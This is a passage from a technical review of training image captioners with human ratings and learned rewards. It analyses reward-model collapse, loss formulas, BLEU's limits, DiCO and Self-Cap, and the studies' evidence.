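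The policy gradient explains each step of this collapse. Suppose recent captions have an average predicted rating of 0.6 and the captioner samples an empty string with a predicted rating of 0.9. The update raises the string's probability with a weight of 0.3, so the captioner samples it more often. The moving-average baseline then rises towards 0.9. A correct caption with a predicted rating of 0.75 was above the baseline but is now below it, so training lowers its probability. Once every sample is the same string, its reward equals the baseline and the policy gradient disappears. Only the cross-entropy term still trains the captioner towards real captions, and its relative weight is small at $\alpha=100$.

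When training maximises only the average reward, the captioner does best by always producing the highest-scoring caption for each image, so its output would be narrow even with a perfect reward model. But a perfect reward model would favour different captions for a castle and a cat. The captioner used one string for every image because the reward model gave that string a high score regardless of the image.

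Sharma and colleagues added rules to block some of these failures, but expected the reward model to keep failing elsewhere in the vast space of possible captions. They compared the collapse to that of generative adversarial networks, where a generator trains against a second network that is trained to recognise its output. The second network keeps learning, so it can adapt when the generator exploits a new flaw. Their reward model stayed fixed, so the captioner could exploit the same flaw for the rest of training.

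The off-policy method cannot collapse in this way, because an empty string has no human rating and receives a weight of zero. For the same reason, the ratings cannot penalize a new mistake. If training makes the captioner produce an error that no earlier model made, only the cross-entropy term and the competition for probability among captions can reduce that error's probability.

### Computing cost

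The reward model increased the number of parameters by 65% and more than doubled the memory needed to compute gradients. On-policy training also had to generate each caption one word at a time, whereas a Transformer can process a known caption in parallel. Overall, on-policy training took more than ten times as long to process the same number of examples.

Off-policy training took no more compute than cross-entropy training. It computes the same log-probability of a stored caption, then multiplies the gradient by the rating term and the importance weight. This gives a group that already has ratings a strong practical reason to use the method, even if a better reward model could make on-policy training competitive in quality.

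### Other explanations for the on-policy failure

Sharma and colleagues blame the on-policy result on a reward model that fails to generalise. The evidence for this is direct in the case of the collapse, since nothing else in the training set-up explains why the reward model would give a full stop a score above 0.9. It is less clear in the main comparison, where the on-policy model failed to improve but did not collapse, and several differences could account for that.

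One is the on-policy batch size, which Sharma and colleagues reduced "by a 0.25 factor" to fit the reward model into memory. That could mean a quarter of the original size or a quarter less. Smaller batches make an already noisy policy gradient noisier, which could have hidden a small real benefit.

The same $\alpha$ also affects the two methods differently. The on-policy objective covers every caption that the model can produce, while the off-policy objective covers only the rated ones. If the rated captions hold 5% of the captioner's probability for an image, the off-policy term acts on a twentieth as much probability, so setting $\alpha$ to 100 gives the reward much more weight on-policy. This difference in scale may explain some of the contrast in the $\alpha$ test, but it cannot explain why the reward model gave an empty caption a high score.

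The quality of the reward model matters most. With a rank correlation of about 0.52, the reward model puts many pairs of captions in the wrong order, and its training data contained no deliberately broken sentences. Sharma and colleagues could have collected ratings for the on-policy model's strange captions and retrained the reward model on them. Their experiment tested one fixed reward model with limited coverage, so it does not show that on-policy training is worse in general. They acknowledge that their conclusion "may not be definitive".

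The comparison also changed two things at once, since the off-policy method used both stored captions and true human ratings. A simple test to separate their effects would be to run the off-policy method on the same stored captions, but with the reward model's predictions in place of the human ratings. If the captions still improved, the reward model would be adequate on familiar captions, and the on-policy method likely failed because it sampled captions outside the reward model's range. If the improvement vanished, errors in the predicted ratings would be enough to explain the on-policy failure.

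## Subtracting a critic's score from the cross-entropy

Sharma and colleagues let ratings influence the captioner through a policy gradient, with cross-entropy on reference captions as a second term. Adarsh, Arun and Aravindh (2024), in *Enhancing Image Caption Generation Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, tried a simpler combination on a much smaller dataset. They trained a reward model, which they call a critic, to predict human ratings, and subtracted its score from the cross-entropy loss. This gives a better caption a lower loss, but if the critic scores captions that the captioner has already generated, the score in the published formula has no direct effect on what the captioner learns.

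### Ratings, critic and loss

Adarsh and colleagues used Flickr8k, a collection of about 8,000 photographs with five reference captions each. A network pretrained to classify images converted each photograph into features, and a recurrent network, which processes text one word at a time, produced the caption. They trained the base captioner with cross-entropy for ten passes over the data.

People then rated its captions for all the validation images and some of the training images, from −1 (completely irrelevant to the image) to +1 (entirely relevant). A caption that got a man and a horse right but was badly wrong about grass and dogs received −0.3. Another, which correctly mentioned a dog and grass, received 1.0. The critic learned to predict these ratings from an image and a caption. Adarsh and colleagues do not report how many people rated each caption, how well the raters agreed, or how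 accurate the critic was on new captions.

In the last stage, the captioner generated a caption for each training image and the critic scored it. The loss was

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}y_{ij}\log p_{ij}-f$$

Here $N$ is the number of words in the target caption, $M$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the captioner gives to word $j$ at position $i$. The value $y_{ij}$ is 1 if word $j$ is the target word at that position and 0 otherwise. The published definitions of $i$ and $j$ conflict, but this reading matches the rest of the description. The first term is the usual cross-entropy, averaged over the words, and the last term, $f$, is the critic's score.

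The source of the target captions is unclear. Adarsh and colleagues call them "human-preferred" in some places and "human-provided" in another. The captions could be the original Flickr8k references or new ones that the raters chose or wrote, and the interpretation of the result depends on which they are.

### Why the score has no effect on the update

Suppose the cross-entropy for an image is 2.30, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.1 for each target word. If the critic scores the generated caption −0.3, the loss is $2.30-(-0.3)=2.60$. If the score is +1.0, the loss is 1.30. The second loss is half the first, but training uses only the loss's gradient with respect to the captioner's parameters $\theta$.

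Once the captioner has generated a caption $\hat c$, the critic receives a fixed list of words. Its score depends on those words, the image and the critic's own parameters, none of which contain $\theta$. Differentiating the loss therefore gives

$$\nabla_\theta L=\nabla_\theta L_{\text{XE}}-\nabla_\theta f(\hat c,I)=\nabla_\theta L_{\text{XE}}-0$$

The update is the same for a score of −0.3, a score of +1.0, or no critic at all.

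Changing $\theta$ can change the caption and therefore its score, but only through the choice of words, which has no useful derivative. Suppose the captioner gives "cat" a probability of 0.52 and "dog" 0.48, and the critic would give the cat caption −0.3 and the dog caption +1.0. Greedy decoding chooses "cat". If an update changes the probabilities to 0.51 and 0.49, the choice is the same and the score is still −0.3. The score jumps to +1.0 only when "dog" overtakes "cat", so its derivative is zero on either side of the jump and undefined at the jump. Random sampling has the same problem. *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution* (2016) explains that when a network generates a sequence, a sampled word has zero gradient because the operation that picks it is not differentiable.

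Unlike the score of one finished caption, the average score over all captions the captioner might produce changes smoothly with the parameters. In the example, the average is $0.52\times(-0.3)+0.48\times1.0=0.324$, and the small update raises it to 0.337. The policy gradient estimates the slope of this average, whereas the published formula differentiates the score of one finished caption.

This analysis is of the equation, and the program may have done something else. Adarsh and colleagues do not explain how gradients pass through the critic. The score would have an effect if their code fed the critic probabilities instead of words, or if the critic and the captioner shared trainable layers. It could also have an indirect effect, for instance if the program used the loss value to decide when to stop training or lower the learning rate.

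Adarsh and colleagues suggest that their loss could make training converge faster, but they show loss curves only for the base captioner. A curve for the new loss would need careful interpretation, because if ordinary cross-entropy training alone improved the captions, the critic's scores would still rise and lower the combined loss further.

### Multiplying the score by the log-probability

One repair is to multiply the score by the log-probability of the generated caption, while still treating the score as a constant:

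$$L_1=L_{\text{XE}}-f(\hat c,I)\,\log p_\theta(\hat c\mid I)$$

The log-probability depends on $\theta$, so the score now determines the direction and size of an update. The second term is a policy-gradient loss. Adding it to cross-entropy gives essentially the on-policy loss of Sharma and colleagues, without their baseline.

| Critic's score | Published loss | Score's effect on the update as published | Score's effect after the repair |
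|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 2.60 | None | Lowers the caption's probability, with weight 0.3 |
| 0 | 2.30 | None | None |
| +1.0 | 1.30 | None | Raises the caption's probability, with weight 1.0 |

A baseline is less necessary when the rating scale includes negative values, because training already makes captions with negative scores less likely. But zero is the midpoint of the scale, not the average score, so subtracting a baseline would still help.

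The method adds little computation because it already generates and scores a caption for every training image. It only has to compute that caption's log-probability and differentiate it. The main drawback is noise, since a single score still applies to both the right and wrong words in a caption. Scoring the caption after each word would give more precise information, but some methods that do this run the scoring network once per word. *Adversarial Semantic Alignment for Improved Image Captions* (2018) uses SCST, which needs a score only for the finished caption.

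The repair must also account for the published cross-entropy being an average over words, whereas $\log p_\theta(\hat c\mid I)$ is a sum. For ten-word captions, a score of +1.0 would weigh ten times as heavily on each generated word as the cross-entropy does on each target word. Dividing the new term by the caption's length, or giving it a smaller weight, would make the two weights comparable.

The other detail is that Adarsh and colleagues generate captions with a temperature, a setting that controls how random the captioner's word choices are. At any temperature other than 1, the captions no longer come from the distribution $p_\theta$ in the loss, so the policy gradient needs an importance weight to correct for the difference. Greedy captions would be worse still, because alternative captions would never be scored.

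### Passing word probabilities to the critic

The other repair keeps the subtraction but changes what the critic reads. Networks usually represent a word as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary. The captioner can pass its probabilities instead, so that the critic receives 0.52 for "cat" and 0.48 for "dog" at the same position. These numbers vary smoothly with $\theta$, and the chain rule carries the critic's gradient back to the captioner:

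$$\nabla_\theta f=\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial p_{ij}}\,\nabla_\theta p_{ij}$$

The factor $\partial f/\partial p_{ij}$ estimates how the score would change if word $j$ became more probable at position $i$. This gives the captioner separate information about each word, which a single score for the whole caption cannot provide.

However, the critic was trained on real captions, which never contain a word that is 52% cat and 48% dog, so its score for such a mixture may mean little. *Speaking the Same Language* (2017) describes a related failure with a discriminator, a network trained to tell generated captions from human ones. Human captions contain only definite words, so the discriminator could easily distinguish them from the captioner's probabilities, and training failed.

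The cross-entropy step already computes a set of probabilities, so passing those to the critic would take little extra computation. But the captioner predicts each of them from the preceding words of the target caption, not from words it generated itself. The critic's score would therefore be a poor measure of the captions that the captioner produces by itself.

Gumbel-Softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) introduced in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, makes the input look more like real words. It adds random noise $g_j$ to each word's log-probability and sharpens the result:

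$$y_j=\frac{e^{(\log p_j+g_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{(\log p_k+g_k)/\tau}}$$

The noise is drawn from the Gumbel distribution so that each word has the largest value with a frequency equal to its probability. The temperature $\tau$ controls the sharpness. Suppose the noise is 0.1 for "cat" and 0.9 for "dog". With $\tau=1$, the critic receives 0.67 for "dog", and with $\tau=0.1$ it receives 0.999. A low temperature gives the critic something close to a real word, but *Cooperative image captioning* (2019) warns that the gradients then vary widely from one sample to the next.

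A variant called straight-through Gumbel-Softmax gives the critic a definite word, so the critic scores realistic captions. However, it computes the gradient as if the critic had received the mixture, a slightly different input. *Speaking the Same Language* reports successful training with this variant.

This repair also requires the critic to be differentiable and to use the captioner's vocabulary, so neither a person nor a word-counting program could replace it. Training takes more memory too, because it must store the intermediate results of both networks to compute the gradient.

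Some evidence favours the policy gradient. *Goal-driven text descriptions for images* (2021) rewards captions that distinguish an image from others, and finds that SCST works better than Gumbel-Softmax or another continuous approximation. That is a different reward, so the order could change with a critic of human ratings. It also finds that its reward does not produce captions that suit people, because poor fluency does not directly lower the reward. Adarsh and colleagues asked their raters about relevance, so a critic like theirs might also fail to penalise poor fluency, even with a working gradient, and the cross-entropy term would have to keep the sentences fluent.

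### The BLEU result

The base captioner had a BLEU score of 9.19, and the captioner after the last stage had 13.5. BLEU comes from machine translation and measures how many of a candidate's phrases also occur in human-written references. In its most common form, BLEU-4, it is

$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\cdot(P_1P_2P_3P_4)^{1/4},\qquad \text{BP}=\min\big(1,\,e^{1-\ell_r/\ell_c}\big)$$

$P_n$ is the share of the candidates' $n$-word phrases that appear in the references, counted over the whole test set, with a limit on credit for repetition. The factor BP penalises the candidates when their total length $\ell_c$ is less than the references' total length $\ell_r$. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

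If the reference caption is "a dog sitting on a sidewalk", the candidate "a cat sitting on a sidewalk" matches five of six single words, three of five word pairs, two of four triples and one of three four-word phrases. Its BLEU-4 is 53.7, although it names the wrong animal. The candidate "a puppy rests on the pavement" may describe the photograph well, but it scores 0 because it shares no two-word phrase with the reference. Extra references would reduce this problem but not remove it.

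BLEU is therefore a weak guide to human judgment of captions. *EXPERT* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists a rank correlation of 30.8 between BLEU-4 and expert ratings of Flickr8k captions, well below those of CIDEr and CLIP-Score. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares 33 automatic scores on the same ratings and ranks BLEU-4 last.

The published figures also lack the details needed for comparison with other work. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, shows that BLEU depends on settings that papers often omit. One translation system scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two, and common ways of preparing the reference text changed scores by up to 1.8 points. Adarsh and colleagues removed capitals, punctuation and numbers from their references, but do not give the phrase length, the number of references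 per candidate or the images they tested. A score as low as 9.19 suggests BLEU-4, since even a poor caption usually shares more than a tenth of its words with a reference. If they scored both captioners the same way, the 4.3-point gain is still a meaningful difference in overlap with human captions.

### What could have produced the gain

Cross-entropy alone could explain this gain. The last stage gave the captioner more training on human captions, and BLEU measures similarity to human captions. If the targets were corrections of the captioner's own mistakes, they may have been especially useful because they supplied the right word where it had chosen a wrong one. That would be a benefit of human feedback, but it would come from the captions rather than the ratings or the critic.

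Adarsh and colleagues did not run an ablation, which removes one part of a method to measure its contribution. The most informative ablation would repeat the last stage without the critic, using the same target captions and number of updates. If the analysis of the equation is right and the score had no indirect influence, the two captioners should differ only by chance. A third run with one of the repairs would test whether the critic's ratings help once they can affect the update. A fourth, trained further on the original Flickr8k references, would show whether the human-preferred captions were better targets than those references.

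None of these runs would show that people prefer the new captions. Adarsh and colleagues support that claim with their own visual inspection of a few examples, and they acknowledge that some captions still need improvement. A side-by-side comparison by new judges, like the one Sharma and colleagues ran, would test the paper's central claim much more directly than BLEU does.

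## Ranking captions with an image-text evaluator

Adarsh and colleagues had to collect the ratings they used to train their critic. A developer could instead use an existing critic such as CLIP-Score, which needs no reference captions, matches human grades better than CIDEr does, and can serve as the reward in SCST without further work. But when Moratelli and colleagues used it as the reward, the captioner learned to produce gibberish that scored highly.

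The captioner was a small Transformer trained on COCO, with image features from ViT-L/14, a large CLIP image encoder. After cross-entropy training it had a CLIP-Score of 0.758 and a CIDEr of 126.6. SCST with CLIP-Score as the reward raised CLIP-Score to 0.865 but cut CIDEr to 1.1, and a grammar classifier accepted only 2.6% of the resulting captions.

A CIDEr near zero doesn't prove that captions are bad. *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training* (Sarto, Moratelli and colleagues, 2024) reports a CIDEr of 0.0 for ShareGPT4V, a model that writes long, detailed descriptions, and only 87.6 for captions that people wrote. But the captions produced with PAC-Score, a relative of CLIP-Score, as the reward were clearly bad. One began "A rusted rusty rusty rusty rusty rusty rusty scissors in a garden". Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) had already seen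 the same problem with CLIP-Score in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*. Their captioner ended its descriptions of some elephants by a tree and of a man cycling past a train with the same four words, "motion stance ear stance".

This collapse differs from the one that Sharma and colleagues saw, where every image received the same empty string. Because CLIP-Score depends on the image, the captions still named the right objects, with nonsense around them. They also became easier to match to their images. When CLIP searched the test set for the image that best matched each caption, it ranked the right one first 43.3% of the time, up from 27.7%. But the search used the same version of CLIP as the reward, so it misses the same errors as the reward.

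### How CLIP-Score and PAC-Score learn to match text and images

CLIP trains on batches of $N$ images with their captions. For each image vector $\mathbf v_i$, it learns to pick out the matching caption vector $\mathbf t_i$ from all the captions in the batch:

$$L_{\text{CLIP}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\cos(\mathbf v_i,\mathbf t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\cos(\mathbf v_i,\mathbf t_j)/\tau}}$$

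The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates similar scores. A mirror-image term picks out the right image for each caption.

Every wrong caption in the sum belongs to another image. For a photograph of rusty scissors, CLIP learns to score a caption about scissors above captions about cows and trains. The loss never trains it to score that caption above a scrambled or repetitive version of the same words. This fits Sarto and colleagues' observation that CLIP matches images with bags of words, without regard to syntax.

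In *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Image and Video Captioning Evaluation*, Sarto, Barraco and colleagues (2023) built PAC-Score by training CLIP's final layers further on COCO, whose captions are cleaner than web text. They also used a captioner to write an extra caption for each image and an image generator to make an extra image for each human caption. The loss counts both as correct matches, with small weights. A later version, PAC-S++, adapts all the layers.

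The table compares the scores with human judgments. The first three columns give rank correlations with expert grades, crowd workers' yes-or-no votes, and ratings from 1 to 5. These columns use different variants of Kendall's tau, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The last column gives the percentage of pairs in which the score favoured the machine-written caption that most people preferred.

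| Score | Expert grades (Flickr8k) | Crowd votes (Flickr8k) | Ratings (Composite) | Choice between two machine captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 43.9 | 24.6 | 37.7 | 65.2 |
| CLIP-Score | 51.2 | 34.4 | 53.8 | 72.0 |
| PAC-Score | 54.3 | 36.0 | 55.7 | – |
| PAC-S++ | 54.5 | 37.0 | 58.3 | 73.6 |

The last column is the most relevant to using the evaluator as a reward, since training compares machine-written captions of the same image. CLIP-Score agrees with the majority in 72% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy is probably lower for candidates from a single beam search, which often differ by only a word or two. Moratelli and colleagues note that CLIP-based scores change little when a caption changes slightly.

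### Adding a grammar score to the reward

Cho and colleagues tried to repair the reward. They took reference captions and damaged them by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words. A small network on top of CLIP's text encoder then learned to estimate the probability $g(c)$ that a caption was an undamaged original. The new reward was

$$r(c,I)=2\cdot\text{CLIP-S}(c,I)+g(c)$$

Training the captioner with CLIP-Score alone as the reward gave a CIDEr of 11.2. Adding a grammar term raised CIDEr to 71.0 but lowered the average CLIP-Score from 0.860 to 0.793, still above the cross-entropy model's 0.758. Computing the reward requires no reference captions, although the grammar network was trained on them.

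Cho and colleagues also asked ten people to compare captions for 50 images. The captioner with the grammar term won 51.0% of overall judgments against a CIDEr-trained model and lost 30.8%, and the rest were ties. Against the cross-entropy model, it won 49.0% and lost 41.8%. This second result is weak support for Cho and colleagues' claim that annotators "strongly prefer" their captions. Excluding ties, their captioner won 54% of about 454 judgments, 1.7 standard errors above an even split. The true uncertainty is larger because the judgments cover only 50 images.

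### One winner and several losers

Moratelli and colleagues changed the loss and kept the evaluator as it was. Their method, Direct CLIP-based Optimization (DiCO), adapts DPO to preferences from an automatic score instead of people. At each training step, the captioner uses beam search to produce $k+1$ candidates for an image, with $k=4$ in the main experiments. The evaluator $E$, either CLIP-Score or PAC-Score, scores them. The highest-scoring caption is the winner $c_w$, and the others are the losers $c_1,\dots,c_k$.

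Each loser receives a weight that grows with its distance from the winner:

$$\gamma_i=\frac{e^{(E(c_w,I)-E(c_i,I))/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{(E(c_w,I)-E(c_j,I))/\tau}}$$

The weights add up to 1. Here $\tau$ is $1/300$, which magnifies the small differences between CLIP-based scores.

The next step is a Bradley-Terry loss that compares the winner's reward with the weighted average reward of the losers:

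$$L_R=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(r(c_w,I)-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\,r(c_i,I)\Big)\Big]$$

As in DPO, the reward of a caption can be written in terms of the best captioner under the KL-penalised objective, as $\beta\log\frac{p^*(c\mid I)}{p_0(c\mid I)}+\beta\log Z(I)$. Substituting this into the loss leaves the following terms in $Z$:

$$\beta\log Z(I)-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\,\beta\log Z(I)=\beta\log Z(I)\Big(1-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\Big)=0$$

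The normalising constant disappears because the weights add up to 1. With any other total, part of it would remain, and nobody could compute the loss. Putting the captioner in training, $p_\theta$, in the place of $p^*$ gives

$$L_{\text{DiCO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(c_w\mid I)}{p_0(c_w\mid I)}-\beta\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\log\frac{p_\theta(c_i\mid I)}{p_0(c_i\mid I)}\right)\right]$$

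With a single loser, this is the DPO loss. The captioner generates the candidates during training, so the method is on-policy, unlike basic DPO.

Consider three candidates for the earlier photograph of a dog, with invented scores and $\beta=0.2$, the value in the main experiments.

| Candidate | Score | Weight $\gamma$ | Change in probability | Logarithm of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a brown dog sitting on a sidewalk | 0.800 | winner | × 1.5 | 0.405 |
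| a dog sitting on a sidewalk | 0.795 | 0.18 | × 1.2 | 0.182 |
| a cat sitting on a sidewalk | 0.790 | 0.82 | × 0.5 | −0.693 |

The two losing captions score 0.005 and 0.010 below the winner. Dividing these gaps by $\tau$ gives 1.5 and 3, whose exponentials are 4.5 and 20.1. Normalizing these gives weights of 0.18 and 0.82. With $\tau=1$, both weights would be almost exactly one half.

Before training, every probability ratio is 1 and the loss is 0.693. The first update raises the winner's log-probability with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(0)=0.1$ and lowers the cat caption's with a weight of 0.082 and the plain dog caption's with a weight of only 0.018. Suppose the probabilities then change as the table shows. The weighted average of the losers' log-ratios is $0.18\times0.182-0.82\times0.693=-0.533$. The winner's log-ratio is higher by $0.405+0.533=0.939$, and multiplying this difference by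 $\beta$ gives 0.188. Since $\sigma(0.188)=0.547$, the loss is now $-\log 0.547=0.604$. The loss fell even though the plain dog caption also became more probable, because that caption has little weight.

DiCO's weights depend on how the losing captions compare with one another, so the size of the winner's lead doesn't affect how strongly the first update reinforces it. A caption that leads by 0.0005 is reinforced as strongly as one that leads by 0.05, whereas SCST would give the first a hundredth of the second's weight. DiCO therefore treats a difference that may be noise in the evaluator as a full preference.

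### Results on automatic scores

The table gives results on the COCO test set with ViT-L/14 features. "Image found" is the percentage of captions for which CLIP ranked the right image first. The methods in the last three rows use PPO, a policy gradient algorithm.

| Training and reward | CIDEr | CLIP-Score | PAC-Score | Image found | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 126.6 | 0.758 | 0.831 | 27.7 | – |
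| SCST, CLIP-Score | 1.1 | 0.865 | 0.834 | 43.3 | 2.6 |
| DiCO, CLIP-Score | 82.6 | 0.837 | 0.856 | 46.5 | 95.4 |
| SCST, PAC-Score | 51.1 | 0.805 | 0.862 | 46.7 | 72.6 |
| DiCO, PAC-Score | 89.1 | 0.812 | 0.877 | 50.9 | 94.3 |
| PPO, human ratings | 57.9 | 0.745 | 0.819 | 24.7 | – |
| PPO, CLIP-Score | 2.3 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 19.5 | – |
| PPO, PAC-Score | 2.0 | 0.726 | 0.790 | 18.1 | – |

DiCO avoids the collapse with either evaluator. With CLIP-Score as the reward, it raises CLIP-Score less than SCST does, but it also raises PAC-Score from 0.831 to 0.856, which SCST barely changes. A gain on both scores is more likely to reflect better captions, but this evidence is limited because PAC-Score started from CLIP's weights and may share many of CLIP's faults.

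DiCO's CIDEr of 89.1 is about 40 points lower than the cross-entropy model's. This need not mean its captions are worse, since human captions score 87.6. DiCO's captions became more specific, which CIDEr does not reward. DiCO also did better than SCST on photographs unlike COCO's. On VizWiz, a collection of pictures taken by blind people, its CIDEr was 40.6 with PAC-Score as the reward, compared with 26.8 for SCST.

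Moratelli and colleagues tried six values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.3. High values kept CIDEr above 100 but limited the gains in CLIP-Score and PAC-Score, while low values allowed larger gains but lowered CIDEr. The number of losers has a similar effect. With PAC-Score as the reward, one loser gave a CIDEr of 109.5 and a PAC-Score of 0.861, compared with 89.1 and 0.877 for four losers. Seven losers lowered CIDEr further without raising PAC-Score.

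The weights $\gamma_i$ contribute much less. With PAC-Score as the reward, giving all losers equal weight lowered PAC-Score from 0.877 to 0.875 but raised CIDEr from 89.1 to 91.7. With CLIP-Score as the reward, equal weights lowered CIDEr from 82.6 to 79.5. Most of DiCO's advantage over SCST must come from the rest of the loss, which keeps the captioner close to its starting point.

That advantage nearly disappears when the reward is CIDEr. DiCO reached a CIDEr of up to 144.2, compared with 143.3 for SCST. But DiCO may still avoid incomplete endings, a flaw that CIDEr doesn't detect. In tests by Sarto and colleagues, 32.3% of captions from a CIDEr-trained SCST model ended in a word such as "a" or "on", compared with 0.3% after cross-entropy training alone. In an example from Moratelli and colleagues, the SCST caption describes a woman lying "under an umbrella on a", while the DiCO caption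 describes her lying "on the beach".

### The comparison with human ratings

In an appendix, Moratelli and colleagues tested their view that human judgments of captions were too scarce to train a reward model. They combined three datasets of human ratings, covering about 50,000 captions of 3,500 images. They formed pairs from the combined data, trained a reward model on them, and optimised the captioner with PPO. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual procedure for language models.

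The resulting captioner did worse than the starting one on every score Moratelli and colleagues report. CIDEr fell from 126.6 to 57.9, and CLIP-Score from 0.758 to 0.745. They attribute this to the small amount of data.

The other two PPO runs suggest a different explanation. They used CLIP-Score and PAC-Score as rewards, so a shortage of human ratings could not have affected them. Yet training on CLIP-Score lowered CLIP-Score from 0.758 to 0.732, and training on PAC-Score lowered PAC-Score from 0.831 to 0.790. A captioner that exploits its reward should score higher on it, as SCST did. PPO's failure to raise the reward it was trained on points to a problem with the training set-up, such as a poor choice of step size. The same problem could have spoiled the run with human ratings.

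The comparison therefore doesn't show that 50,000 ratings are too few. A larger set was available, since Sharma and colleagues had used about 130,000 rated captions. But their reward model also failed on-policy, so more ratings might not have been enough.

### The user study

More than 50 people compared captions from DiCO, which was trained with PAC-Score, with those from seven other captioners on 1,000 random COCO test images. They chose which caption would be more helpful to someone who could not see the image, and which was more correct in grammar and content. Equivalent captions received half a point each. GPT-3.5 made the same comparisons using the reference captions instead of the images. The table gives each competitor's share of the points, so a figure below 50 favours DiCO.

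| Competitor | Helpfulness | Correctness | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 49.1 | 48.6 | 51.2 |
| SCST, PAC-Score | 44.6 | 40.6 | 48.5 |
| Cho and colleagues, with grammar score | 41.3 | 36.7 | 43.0 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 33.3 | 42.9 | 44.8 |
| SmallCap | 27.8 | 36.1 | 50.0 |
| ZeroCap | 20.3 | 27.8 | 20.8 |
| Cho and colleagues, CLIP-Score | 11.2 | 17.9 | 21.5 |

BLIP-2, MiniGPT-v2, SmallCap and ZeroCap build on pretrained language models. The study collected about 3,000 evaluations, or roughly 430 per comparison if they were spread evenly. That gives a standard error of up to 2.4 points, so BLIP-2 and DiCO are tied. This is a good result for DiCO, which is much smaller, and it shows that CIDEr is a poor measure of preference, since BLIP-2 scored 145.8 on CIDEr and DiCO 89.1.

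DiCO's lead over SCST with the same reward is clear for correctness but modest for helpfulness. People seem to have found many of SCST's repetitive captions usable. SCST training was also stopped early, before the captions deteriorated further. The comparison with Cho and colleagues is less direct because their captioner used a weaker image encoder, so some of DiCO's advantage there may come from better image features.

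GPT-3.5 was a poor substitute for the human judges in at least one case. It rated SmallCap and DiCO as equal, while people gave DiCO 72% of the points for helpfulness.

The study does not compare DiCO with the same captioner after cross-entropy training alone, a comparison Sharma and colleagues did make for their method. That comparison would show whether DiCO's fine-tuning produced captions that people like better. DiCO's wins over other systems could partly reflect the architecture, the image features or the COCO training data.

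### Reference captions in the background

Reference captions influence DiCO's results even though its loss doesn't use them. The captioner was first trained on them with cross-entropy, and DiCO's loss then keeps it close to that starting model. PAC-Score, the evaluator that ranks the captions, was also trained on COCO's human captions.

Reference captions decided when to stop training, too. Moratelli and colleagues chose the epoch with the highest validation score on a reference-based version of the reward. For CLIP-Score, this is

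$$\text{RefCLIP-S}(c,I)=\text{H}\Big(\text{CLIP-S}(c,I),\ \max\big(0,\max_{s}\cos(\mathbf c,\mathbf s)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\mathbf s$ is the vector of a reference caption $s$, and H is the harmonic mean, which is high only when both numbers are high. A caption that moves far from all the references gets a lower score even if its CLIP-Score keeps rising.

The rule also applied to SCST and probably helped it more. With PAC-Score as the reward, the rule selected SCST's first epoch because the reference-based score was already falling. After longer training, sample captions for unrelated pictures ended in phrases such as "surface poles leg" and "surface poles hand". DiCO depended less on early stopping because its reference-based scores rose during fine-tuning. A developer without reference captions would still need another way to decide when to stop, such as a small set of new human judgments.

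### Repairing the evaluator instead

In *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, the same group (Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues, 2024) kept SCST but retrained the evaluator, a method they call Self-Cap. They first ran SCST with reference-based versions of CLIP-Score and PAC-Score, and collected one flawed caption per image from each run. Then they trained CLIP again with these captions as extra wrong answers. For a batch of $N$ images, CLIP must match each image with its human caption among $3N$ candidates. Two of the wrong candidates may describe the right objects in bad English, a kind of wrong answer that CLIP's original training lacked.

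The repair worked about as well as DiCO on automatic scores. With ViT-B/32, a smaller image encoder, SCST on the original CLIP-Score gave a CIDEr of 1.1 and about 11.2 repeated words per caption. Self-Cap reached a CIDEr of 81.4 with 2.6 repeated words, and DiCO with the unrepaired CLIP-Score reached 81.7 with 1.9. These results suggest that SCST collapses when the captioner is free to move far from its starting point and the evaluator has a flaw that is easy to exploit. Removing either condition was enough to prevent collapse here.

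Better agreement with human ratings does not by itself make an evaluator harder to exploit. PAC-S++ agrees with people better than PAC-Score in all three rating datasets, most clearly on Composite. But when Sarto and colleagues used it as an SCST reward with ViT-L/14 features, CIDEr was 51.8, almost the same as the 51.1 that Moratelli and colleagues obtained with PAC-Score. The rating datasets contain ordinary good and bad captions, few of which resemble what a captioner produces after thousands of updates to increase the score. Adding references to the reward raised CIDEr much more, to 118.9, although a reward that measures similarity to references will naturally favour CIDEr.

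Self-Cap addresses this gap by training the evaluator on captions that exploited earlier evaluators. It does this only once, and the new evaluator then stays fixed, so a captioner trained against it for long enough could learn to exploit a flaw that those captions did not.

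## Captions that people corrected or wrote themselves

A rating or a CLIP-Score can show that a caption is poor, but it does not provide a better one. People can provide one by correcting the captioner's sentence or writing their own. A correction shows which words were wrong, whereas a caption written from scratch differs from the captioner's in many ways at once, so the captioner may learn the writer's style instead of becoming more accurate.

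### A reward for each phrase

Ling and Fidler asked annotators to comment on and correct one phrase at a time. Their captioner generates a caption phrase by phrase, using one recurrent network to set each phrase's topic and another to produce its words. Annotators could highlight words only within a single phrase, so each comment dealt with one mistake.

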